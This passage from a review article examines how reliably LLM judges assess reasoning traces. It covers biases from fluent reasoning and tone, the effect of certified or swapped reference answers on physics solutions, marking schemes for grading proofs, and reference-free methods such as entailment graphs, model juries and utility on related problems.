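There is stronger evidence that fluent reasoning can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten judges assess whether answers were correct, first without the reasoning behind them and then with it. The judges did not see the reference answers. The table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-8B wrote all the answers, and only 23.2% were right. Tu and colleagues report errors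 as shares of all answers, which the table converts into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning made Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, much more likely to accept wrong answers. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 catch most of the wrong answers, but Claude also rejected almost half of the right ones. Rejecting a right answer is a mistake when the task is to judge the answer, but it might be correct if the task were to judge the reasoning, since a model can recall a fact correctly and give bad reasons for it. Trace B is a similar case because its answer, 10, is correct but its argument is flawed.

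Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as a statement about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the start, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 24.4% of answers with the original reasoning but only 1% with the irrelevant opening, even though 44.8% of the answers in this experiment were correct. Judges are right to notice irrelevant text, but it doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

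Tone has a large effect too. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better of two responses in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. LLM judges from 2026 had the same bias. The rewriting may also have made the responses less clear, which could justify some of the drop.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded responses, but all five 2026 LLM judges tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were less likely to choose the better response when it was padded. Thinking models often repeat their checks, so a current judge might mark their traces down for length even when the argument is sound. However, these tests compared pairs of finished answers, so they do not show how much a single trace's score would change.

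Judges may also struggle with problems they can't solve themselves. Tu and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably, because assessing reasoning means checking many steps instead of one result. They did not test this. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study that fits the argument. In that study, Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when the text alone was enough to decide between two responses, but fell further behind on mathematics and code.

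The argument has limits, because checking a step can be much easier than finding it. A judge can reject "60 − 20 = 50" without knowing how to solve the tank problem. A missing case in a proof is harder to notice, because nothing written is false and the judge has to work out which cases exist.

### Stronger judges, judges that reason and panels

Using a stronger judge can reduce some biases, but not all of them. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two responses changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by the 2026 LLM judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two judges from 2024. These figures exclude the changes that occur when a judge repeats the same task. The newer judges were no less sensitive to tone or to invented citations. A stronger judge also helps less when the model being judged is strong. In Tu and colleagues' study, every judge accepted more answers after reading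 reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1 than after seeing its answers alone.

A judge can also reason before it gives a verdict. Tu and colleagues had their judges answer directly, so their results may understate how well the same models could judge if they reasoned first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small Qwen3 models, which can run with thinking on or off. The models chose the better of two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, and saw each pair in both orders.

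Turning thinking on raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% in the reasoning category and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat questions. Across all four categories, thinking added about 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Giving the judge seven worked examples instead added 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation. Thinking also made the judge less sensitive to irrelevant cues. Its verdicts stayed the same in about 91% of cases on average, up from 85%.

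Thinking did not help in every case. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the difficult chat questions, which is worse than guessing. On safety questions, a detailed rubric helped the 4-billion-parameter model more than thinking did, probably because the rubric spelled out what a good refusal should contain. Jayarao and colleagues tested only small models on pairs of responses, so the gains may differ when large models judge long reasoning traces.

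Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. The vote is still wrong 10% of the time if they all make mistakes on the same traces. Jayarao and colleagues found that combining repeated outputs from the 4-billion-parameter judge tripled the computation but added less than one point of accuracy on average.

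Different models may also share their mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of the decision models and the 2026 LLM judges, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. Some of the models share a base model, which may explain part of the overlap. A panel of models would therefore probably do little to correct for the effect of an angry tone, for example.

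Another approach is to give each judge a different task. Sheng and colleagues used four judges, each checking inequality proofs for a different kind of fault. This makes each task simpler, but a solution fails if any one judge finds a fault, so each added judge can increase the share of sound solutions that fail. If each of the four wrongly fails 5% of sound solutions, and their errors are independent, about 19% of sound solutions will fail.

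## How a reference answer changes the judgement of reasoning

Some LLM judges, including the one behind the Filtered Reasoning Score, receive the reference answer along with the reasoning. If the reference answer is that the tank takes 10 minutes, a judge may spot a bad subtraction more easily. It can also report an error in a solution ending in 12.5 without checking any of the steps, because the final answer is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tests how much of the benefit comes from each of these effects.

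### Judging physics solutions with and without the answer

The study uses 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The researchers chose text-only questions that have a checkable answer and need several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. The models wrote these steps in their replies, so the judges did not see the models' hidden thinking.

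The researchers recorded whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first to contain a false statement. They counted a false statement as an error even if the model later corrected it, but they did not count leaving out a derivation or trying an approach and dropping it.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No false step** | 130 | 0 |
| **At least one false step** | 24 | 83 |

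The 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step matter most here, because comparing answers cannot reveal their errors.

Eight judges, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, had to decide whether each solution contained an error and name the first false step. The main conditions differed in what the judge knew about the answer:

- Blind: the judge sees only the question and the solution.
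- Unverified: it also sees the reference answer, with a warning that this may be wrong.
- Certified: the prompt presents the reference answer as known to be correct, but warns that a right answer can follow a false step.
- Revised: the judge first gives a blind verdict, then sees the certified answer and may change its mind.

The main score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags (its recall) and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the eight judges.

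| Measure | Blind | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Flawed solutions flagged | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Sound solutions passed | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| Flawed solutions flagged at the right step | 0.261 | 0.379 |

With the unverified answer, balanced accuracy was 0.712, so judges gained from seeing the answer and gained again from being told to trust it.

However, the average certified judge does worse than a rule that ignores the reasoning and flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference. The rule catches all 83 solutions with wrong answers but misses the other 24 flawed ones, so its recall is 83/107, or 0.776. It also passes all 130 sound solutions, so its balanced accuracy is (0.776 + 1) / 2, or 0.888.

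The judges' improvement came from the same comparison. Certification raised their recall by 0.299 on solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, recall changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). The interval includes zero, so the result does not establish that certification made the judges worse at finding these errors, but there is no sign that it helped.

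Giving judges the certified answer also hid large differences between them. When blind, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528, barely above guessing, while Fable 5 scored 0.844. With the certified answer, the two flagged 96.2% and 98.8% of the wrong-answer solutions. Among solutions with right answers, the judges' average balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597, because they passed more of the flawed solutions as well as more of the sound ones.

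The revised condition shows the same pattern within individual solutions. After learning the answer, judges flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed right-answer solutions they had passed. They also withdrew flags, some of them correct. Compared with a control in which judges reconsidered without seeing the answer, they withdrew flags from sound solutions 41 percentage points more often and from flawed right-answer solutions 19 points more often.

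The answer did help judges somewhat in finding the error. The share of flawed solutions flagged at exactly the right step rose from 26.1% to 37.9%, and a gain remained after correcting for lucky guesses. This share was highest, at 41.8%, when the judge committed to a verdict before seeing the answer. But the share flagged at a step after the first error also rose, from 20.9% to 34.7%. This would happen if judges worked backwards from a wrong conclusion, although the study does not establish that they did.

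Giving models the correct answer helped even less in another test. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to find wrong steps in PRMBench, the benchmark that sorts errors into classes, with and without the answer. Each model was tested on three groups of errors. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the gain in the twelfth was negligible. GPT-5.4-nano's overall F1 was 0.81 without the answer and 0.78 with it. Each group had only 200 items, so the test could have missed small effects.

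### Swapping the certified answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. To rule out the effect of such differences, the physics researchers kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer labelled as correct in the prompt. They used seven of the eight judges, leaving out Kimi K3 because its provider does not let users reduce the randomness of its output.

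In the first test, the judges saw 82 solutions with wrong answers and were told that each solution's answer was correct. For the tank problem, this would mean showing a judge "60 − 20 = 50, 50 / 4 = 12.5" and telling it that 12.5 is correct. The share of solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than when the judges had the true answer. It was also 0.389 lower than in the blind condition, so the judges missed errors that they would have caught with no answer.

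For 177 of these errors, a judge working blind had already identified the exact step where the solution went wrong. The judge passed only 2 of these solutions when the researchers certified the true answer, but 98 when they certified the matching false answer.

The second test used 50 solutions with no labelled errors. The researchers told the judge that a wrong answer, which another model had given to the same question, was correct. This is like telling the judge of trace A that the answer was 12. The flagging rate rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step within the reasoning instead of the conclusion. The conflicting answer had led it to find fault with steps that had no labelled errors.

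All seven judges, including the strongest, shifted in the same direction in both tests. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions when judging blind but only 19.2% when the prompt labelled their answers correct. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 84.1% and 26.8%.

A judge can reasonably rely on a certified answer. In this collection, 55% of all solutions had no false step, compared with 84% of those with right answers, so learning that an answer is right should make a judge more confident in the reasoning. But answer scoring already supplies that information, and a verdict that relies on it partly measures the answer a second time. This is a problem when the purpose is to learn something about the reasoning that the answer does not show. The researchers recommend including a blind condition and reporting results separately for solutions where the answer does and does not reveal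 the error. Swapping the certified answer is also an easy way to test how far a judge depends on it.

Even the blind judges could read each solution's conclusion. In another condition, the researchers showed them one step at a time and hid the later steps. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614. The missing conclusion may explain some of the fall, but judging every step separately also gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

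### Limits of the physics study

The result for flawed solutions with right answers depends on only 24 cases. The researchers sorted these cases by the role the error played, and most of the errors were harmless.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Flagged when blind | Flagged with certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or in an exploratory line of reasoning | 8 | 45% | 36% |
| In a side claim | 7 | 45% | 38% |
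| Numerical or algebraic slip that left the answer unchanged | 7 | 57% | 55% |
| Load-bearing | 2 | 88% | 56% |

One of the two errors that a final answer depended on came from a question about a model of a violin. It asked which parameter changes when a player puts a mute on the bridge, and whether it goes up or down. The solution argued that an amplitude decreases, but the correct parameter was a resonance frequency. The mute adds mass, which lowers that frequency too, so the final answer was still right.

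If a judge's task is to decide whether the argument supports the answer, passing the other 22 solutions may be correct. Recall fell most on the two errors that the argument depended on, as a critic of certified answers would expect, but two solutions are far too few for a general conclusion.

The labels are another limitation. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated the labels for all 237. The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. These decisions set a label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions that reached the right answer. Labelling also used the reference answers, so it may have missed subtle errors in solutions that reached them.

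These problems hardly affect the first swap test, which mainly requires knowing that an answer is wrong. People agree about that far more often than about where an error begins. The problems affect the second swap test more, because a judge that flagged a solution labelled sound might have found a real error. However, such errors are unlikely to explain all of an increase as large as 0.580.

### Grading proofs with a solution or a marking scheme

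Research on mathematical proofs seems to point the other way, because graders do much better with reference material. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a collection of 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts graded each proof from 0 to 7 with the help of a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from reference solutions. They judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality.

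A marking scheme lists what a proof has to establish and how many points each part is worth. For one problem about the roots of a polynomial, a proof earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that this is impossible. The scheme also limits the total when there is a serious gap, so a proof with a flawed final lemma can earn at most 5 points.

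Ma and colleagues gave six language models different combinations of this material. The table shows the average distance between the models' grades and the experts'.

| Grader | No reference | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
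| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

The marking scheme helped every grader more than the solution did. Without either, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average, and the weakest proofs about 1.7 points too high. It can be hard to judge how complete a proof is without information about what remains to be shown.

Only o3 did best with both documents, and its improvement over the scheme alone, about 0.1 points, is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. The likely explanation is that adding the solution made all six graders more generous. With the scheme alone, o3 was too strict by 0.38 points, so the extra generosity brought its average error close to zero. Four of the other graders were already too generous, and the solution made them more so.

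ProofGrader, the best grader Ma and colleagues found, gives o3 both documents and takes the median of five grades. Its average error was 0.926. They also used it to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those of a grader that could answer only "correct" or "incorrect". The best of the 16 proofs for each problem averaged 4.62.

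Part of the benefit may come from giving the model the same marking schemes that the human graders used. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problem, it became less accurate. The medical study by Zhou and colleagues has the same limitation.

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that a marking scheme helps even when the human graders did not use it. They collected several correct solutions to each problem and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick the group most similar to the proof under review. In one version, the model graded the proof with a solution from that group beside it. In a fuller version, it first broke the solution into main ideas and turned them into a seven-point rubric. The table gives the average grading error on the same seven-point scale for proofs from two collections, MathArena and the IMO Shortlist (problems proposed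 for the International Mathematical Olympiad).

| Material used by the grader | MathArena | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Similar solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Similar solution and basic rubric derived from it | 1.49 | 1.26 |

Most of the gain came with the rubric. Giving every proof the average grade would have produced an error of 1.87 on MathArena and 1.68 on the IMO Shortlist, smaller than the unaided grader's error on each. The extra computation from the fuller procedure's additional model calls does not seem to explain its success, since averaging repeated grades from the unaided grader brought no consistent improvement.

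Another test supports leaving out the worked solution. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) needed a cheap grader to supply rewards while training a small model to write proofs. It tested three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, each given a marking scheme. Adding a reference proof increased the grading error for all three, from 1.19 to 1.26, 1.17 to 1.19 and 1.16 to 1.24. This contradicts the result for o3 on ProofBench but agrees with the results for the other five graders there.

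Generosity can't explain this result, because Qu and colleagues compared only how far each proof's grade was above or below the average for its problem. Adding a point to every proof wouldn't change that measure. The grades treated as correct came from Gemini 3 Pro instead of human experts, so the test shows that a reference proof moved the small graders' grades slightly further from Gemini 3 Pro's, which may not mean they graded worse.

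A judge can be unreliable even when it has a rubric, as Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) found in *QEDBench*. They had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Seven model judges then graded the same proofs with a rubric for each problem. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the proofs the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the strongest judge, passed 38.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

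Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether the choice of rubric matters. One rubric allowed steps that a specialist would consider obvious, while the other penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. The experts had used only the first rubric, so a judge that followed the second faithfully should have agreed with them less. But the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's grades and the experts' fell only from 0.69 under the first rubric to 0.67 under the second. The researchers conclude that the model's own standard of correctness largely overrides the instructions. They did not test the model without a rubric, however, so their result does not show that rubrics are useless.

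### What each kind of reference tells a judge

An answer, a worked solution and a marking scheme give a judge very different information. The table shows how each applies to the faulty trace B (60 − 20 = 50, 50 / 4 = 10) and the sound trace E (60 / 4 = 15, 20 / 4 = 5, 15 − 5 = 10).

| Reference | Example | Trace B | Trace E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 10 | Matches | Matches |
| Worked solution | 60 − 20 = 40, 40 / 4 = 10 | Conflicts at the first step | Differs, although nothing is wrong |
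| Marking scheme | One mark for correctly allowing for the 20 litres left, one for correctly using the rate | No marks | Full marks |

If the final answer is right, the reference answer does not show which steps are wrong, so it is unsurprising that it did not help with the 24 physics solutions. A worked solution gives the judge intermediate results to compare, but the judge still has to decide which differences matter. A marking scheme specifies some of this in advance, which may be why it produced most of the improvement in both proof studies that tested it separately.

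The tasks also differ. The physics judges looked for any false statement, whereas the proof graders decided how complete each argument was, which is what marking schemes are made for. Many proof problems also have no short answer, so a grader can't do well on them just by comparing conclusions.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because reference material can bring a judge's grades closer to an expert's even if knowing the answer does not help the judge find errors behind a right answer. The studies don't show whether a worked solution or a marking scheme would have helped with the 24 physics solutions, since none of them gave the same judges the answer, a worked solution and a marking scheme for the same solutions. A marking scheme might well have been little use for most of the 24, because it lists what an argument needs and many of their errors were in repaired steps or side claims.

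### When the reference is wrong

Benchmarks contain some false reference answers by accident, in addition to the deliberate ones used in the swap tests. The researchers closely examined 99 HLE physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they kept. Other questions had several defensible answers. One, about metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. HLE's answer is based on 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice.

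An evaluator who had not checked the benchmark's answers could have recreated the first swap test by accident. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark, perhaps because it saw that answer in training, the judge receives a flawed solution and is told that its final answer is correct.

A larger audit suggests that HLE's worked solutions are even less reliable than its answers. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with experts and language models. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Among the mathematics questions it revised or marked as uncertain, 36.8% had an invalid answer and 65.9% had an invalid solution. Many of the invalid solutions had missing steps rather than false ones.

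One faulty answer concerned a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the target accepts a proposal when the same model is used as both draft and target. In theory, the rate is exactly 100%, but HLE's answer was that it is lower because of tiny numerical differences between hardware operations.

After the corrections, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help identify suspicious questions, which may have made the corrected set somewhat more favourable to models. Errors that appear only in a worked solution do not affect the usual HLE score, which depends on the final answer, but they would affect the verdicts of a judge given the solution as a guide.

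An incorrect reference answer can also make ordinary marking less accurate. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The models' average mark differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks when they had no solution, and by 8.3% when they had the correct one. When the solution contained deliberate errors, such as a flipped sign or a number multiplied by ten, the difference rose to 31.6%.

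The models still ranked the answers in roughly the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.85 when blind. They had also been told to compare each answer with the supplied solution and be strict, which explains some of their deference to it. Most of the questions were worth only one or two marks, so this mainly tests the marking of short answers.

Judges sometimes disregard a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with false ones, and many judges relied on their own knowledge instead of the false reference, even with prompts designed to prevent this. The paper treats this as a failure because the judge's task was to follow the reference. In a real evaluation with a faulty key, the same behaviour could keep a correct answer from being marked wrong. Judges may defer more on hard physics questions because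 they have no confident answer of their own, but these studies do not test that explanation directly.

A reference can also be true but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) had judges compare 624 factual answers with reference answers. They wrongly accepted only 5 but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references did not include every acceptable answer. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence of an error. Giving the judges independently retrieved facts helped with answers that the references did not settle. On 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but the benchmark labelled wrong, the judges' scores averaged 0.29 to 0.34 with only the references and 0.65 to 0.78 with retrieved facts.

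## Checking reasoning without a reference

A new research problem or a real patient's case may have no reference answer or worked solution to give a judge. PRMs and answer-blind LLM judges can still score the trace, but each relies on one model's opinion of every step. Researchers have tried four other kinds of check.

| Method | What it needs besides the question and the trace | What it returns |
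|---|---|---|
| Comparing the steps | A model that labels how statements relate | Scores for the trace, or a label for each step |
| A jury | Several judges, or several runs of one | A list of faulty steps |
| Related problems | Similar problems with known answers | One score for the whole solution |
| Formal proof | A translation into a formal language | Proved, refuted or undecided, for each translated claim |

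### Similarity and entailment between steps

Early methods used small language models to compare the steps with the question and with each other. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 scores of this kind. Some, such as the scores for missing and redundant steps, need a reference solution. Others need only the question and the trace. One of these turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the sentence of the question that is most similar to each step:

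alignment of a step = (1 + highest cosine similarity) / 2

The average over all steps is the trace's "faithfulness", which here means something close to groundedness. Another score, self-consistency, uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction between any two steps in the trace.

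The tank problem shows the weakness of both scores. "60 − 20 = 50" looks almost the same as "60 − 20 = 40", so it will score about as high on similarity to the question. Self-consistency has the same problem with trace C as Şenol and colleagues' coherence score, because the trace's correction contradicts its slip.

A year later, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, split each step into premises and a conclusion, and used an NLI model to estimate whether the premises entail the conclusion. In one of their examples, a model writes that the Moon is a kind of moon and the Earth is a kind of planet, so both are planets. Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow. They also scored each step for contradictions with the question and earlier conclusions, and used V-information to measure how much the step helps to predict the model's own answer. This last score needs no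 reference, but a step that leads firmly to a wrong answer also scores well. On each measure, a trace's score is that of its worst step.

When a program inserted invented information into correct reasoning, ReCEval's scores correlated with these errors at 0.89, compared with 0.62 for ROSCOE's. On reasoning written by models, ReCEval's scores correlated much more weakly with human ratings of overall quality, at 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.22 on DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs of text. ROSCOE's correlations were 0.28 and 0.19.

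### Searching backwards from a conclusion

A step often depends on several earlier ones together. In trace E (60 / 4 = 15, 20 / 4 = 5, 15 − 5 = 10), neither division supports the subtraction alone. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, handle this by turning the trace into a graph in which a set of steps can jointly support a later one. The method has four stages:

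1. A program splits the reasoning into segments and treats the question as the first segment.
2. A language model labels how sets of earlier segments relate to each later one. The labels are entailment, neutral, contradiction and "implied", which covers weaker support, as when a symptom suggests a diagnosis.
3. A program removes the neutral links, and the implied links between segments that are far apart.
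4. For each segment, the program searches backwards for a set of premises that supports it. Every premise in the set must itself lead back to the question.

A segment is "supported" if the search succeeds. It is "unsupported" if it has links but none of them leads all the way back, and an "orphan" if it has no usable links. Contradicted segments also count as problems. In trace E, both divisions follow from the question and together support the subtraction, so all three steps pass. In trace B, the model should find that the question does not support "60 − 20 = 50", so the division that relies on the 50 fails too. But if the model wrongly labels the subtraction as entailed, the step will still pass, because the search only combines the model's labels.

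Kohli and colleagues tested the method on UroReason, a set of 40 real cases in paediatric urology. For each case, a small Qwen3 thinking model recommended the next clinical step and gave its reasoning. Two physicians labelled each of the 305 segments of reasoning as correct, incorrect, inconclusive or partly true, and only the correct ones counted as sound.

Eight language models also judged the segments directly, and they accepted far too many problem segments. Kohli and colleagues report that the judges' specificity (the share of problem segments they flagged) ranged from 0.04 to 0.41, although their table also lists 0.43 for GPT-5.4-mini. Some of this leniency may come from the labels, since a judge could reasonably accept a cautious statement that the physicians marked as inconclusive.

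The table compares direct judging with the graph method. Balanced F1 combines the first two columns the way ProcessBench's F1 does. Balanced accuracy, calculated here, is the average of those two columns.

| Evaluator | Sound segments passed | Problem segments flagged | Balanced F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B, graph | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
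| Gemma 4, direct | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4, graph | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-120b, direct | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-120b, graph | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, direct | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Kohli and colleagues conclude from the balanced F1 scores that the graph makes evaluation more reliable, but the improvement is smaller than it looks because balanced F1 heavily penalises a judge that accepts nearly everything. The graph method scores between 0.55 and 0.58 on both balanced F1 and balanced accuracy, and tossing a coin for each segment would score 0.5. On balanced accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini do better as direct judges than the graph method does with any model. The graph method flags many more problems, which may matter more in medicine, but it also rejects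 over 40% of the sound segments.

Many of these rejections probably come from unstated knowledge. The method marked 38–46% of the clinical segments as orphans, compared with 26–32% of the segments in mathematics. If a statement follows from the patient's symptoms and a medical fact that the trace never mentions, the search will find no path to it. Kohli and colleagues point out that an orphan may well be true. The labels were informative in one case, though, where the patient had mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum and a narrowed urinary opening. The model leaned towards reassurance without further imaging, while the physician wanted an assessment of urine flow and follow-up imaging. The search marked the model's recommendations as unsupported because they relied on claims with no link to the case.

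On 100 olympiad solutions from Hard2Verify, a benchmark with human labels for each step, the graph method's balanced F1 ranged from 0.60 to 0.68. Compared with direct judging, it raised Gemma 4's score from 0.53 to 0.68 but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 0.68 to 0.63. The best direct judge, DeepSeek V4-Flash, scored 0.72.

### A jury of models

*Reasoning Jury* also uses direct judging, but with several jurors instead of one judge. Each juror is given the question, the trace in numbered steps and the final reply, without a reference answer. It independently lists the defects it finds, with the step numbers, a quotation, an explanation and a severity (neutral, minor, major or fatal) for each. To reach one verdict, either a single model reads the trace and merges the lists, or the jurors debate them under a moderator that is given the discussion but not the question or the trace.

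In one experiment, four open-weight models judged 1,920 attempts by Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight thinking model, at the 30 problems of AIME 2026.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 1,536 | 384 |
| Traces with at least one defect above "neutral" | 505 (33%) | 372 (97%) |
| Defects per trace | 0.99 | 4.86 |
| Fatal defects per trace | 0.17 | 2.31 |

The average of about one defect per trace with a right answer therefore comes from a third of those traces. The jurors' instructions define a fatal defect as one that would teach a false general rule, such as a wrong formula, and rate an isolated arithmetic mistake as only major. A fatal defect therefore need not affect the final answer. A wrong formula that the model later corrects could count as fatal, while an arithmetic slip that ruins the answer might not.

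The large difference between the columns suggests that the jury detects real errors. But these jurors can probably solve many AIME problems, so they may sometimes recognise a wrong answer and then look for a reason. Human labels provide a better test. On Hard2Verify, a jury of three runs of gpt-oss-120b scored a balanced F1 of 82.3, against 69.3 for the best single run. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 on its own and GPT-5.4 scored 83.9. On the longer traces of DeltaBench, the same three-run jury scored only 61.5.

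Three copies of one model probably outperform one copy by so much because a model misses many errors by chance. If each run independently missed 40% of the errors, all three would miss only 6.4%. This benefit comes from pooling the findings, and requiring agreement removes most of it. Jurors seldom flagged exactly the same steps, so a majority vote caught only 38–63% of the errors. Combining everyone's findings captured most of the gain, and debate beat that simpler method in only four of six juries.

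Pooling cannot recover an error that every juror misses. If all the jurors accept a false formula, none will list it as an error, and the result will look the same as a verdict on a sound trace. Three pooled runs of Qwen3.6-27B scored 72.5, well above its best single run but below GPT-5.4 alone, so extra runs did not make up for the errors the model kept missing. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, similarly warn that when a method relies on agreement among a model's own attempts, those attempts may share a misconception.

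Mixing different models may not solve this, because Lukassen and colleagues found that judges' mistakes overlap. The AIME jury found nothing above "neutral" in 12 traces with wrong answers. Some of these could resemble trace D, where the reasoning is sound and only the reported answer is wrong. Others may contain errors that all four jurors missed.

### Usefulness on related problems

Mathematicians sometimes gain confidence in an unproved hypothesis because it leads to many sound results. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, apply a similar idea to solutions that are too difficult to check directly. They give a model the original question and one candidate solution, and then ask it to solve related problems whose answers they know. If the candidate is correct, its method should help. For the tank problem, the model might read trace A and then work out when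 a 75-litre tank that drains at 5 litres a minute will have 20 litres left. The candidate's score is

utility = correct attempts at the related problems / all attempts.

To test this, the researchers collected 70 research-level problems from university mathematicians, who also wrote solutions and one or two related problems for most of them. More than half were too hard for every model tested. One problem is to find a number connected with a group of symmetries known as D₈. The correct answer, 11,504, counts certain classes of the group's elements, but one model confused these classes with another kind of object and answered 170. A related problem is to find the corresponding number for the group E₇, where the same confusion would give a wrong answer.

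Each problem came with nine model-written solutions, four correct and five incorrect. Son and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b both as an ordinary LLM judge and as the solver of the related problems, with 64 runs per solution in each role.

| Measure | LLM judge | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked solution is correct | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| Correct solution ranks above a wrong one (AUC) | 71.4% | 79.6% |
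| Mathematician's solution scores above the average wrong one | 48.6% | 82.9% |

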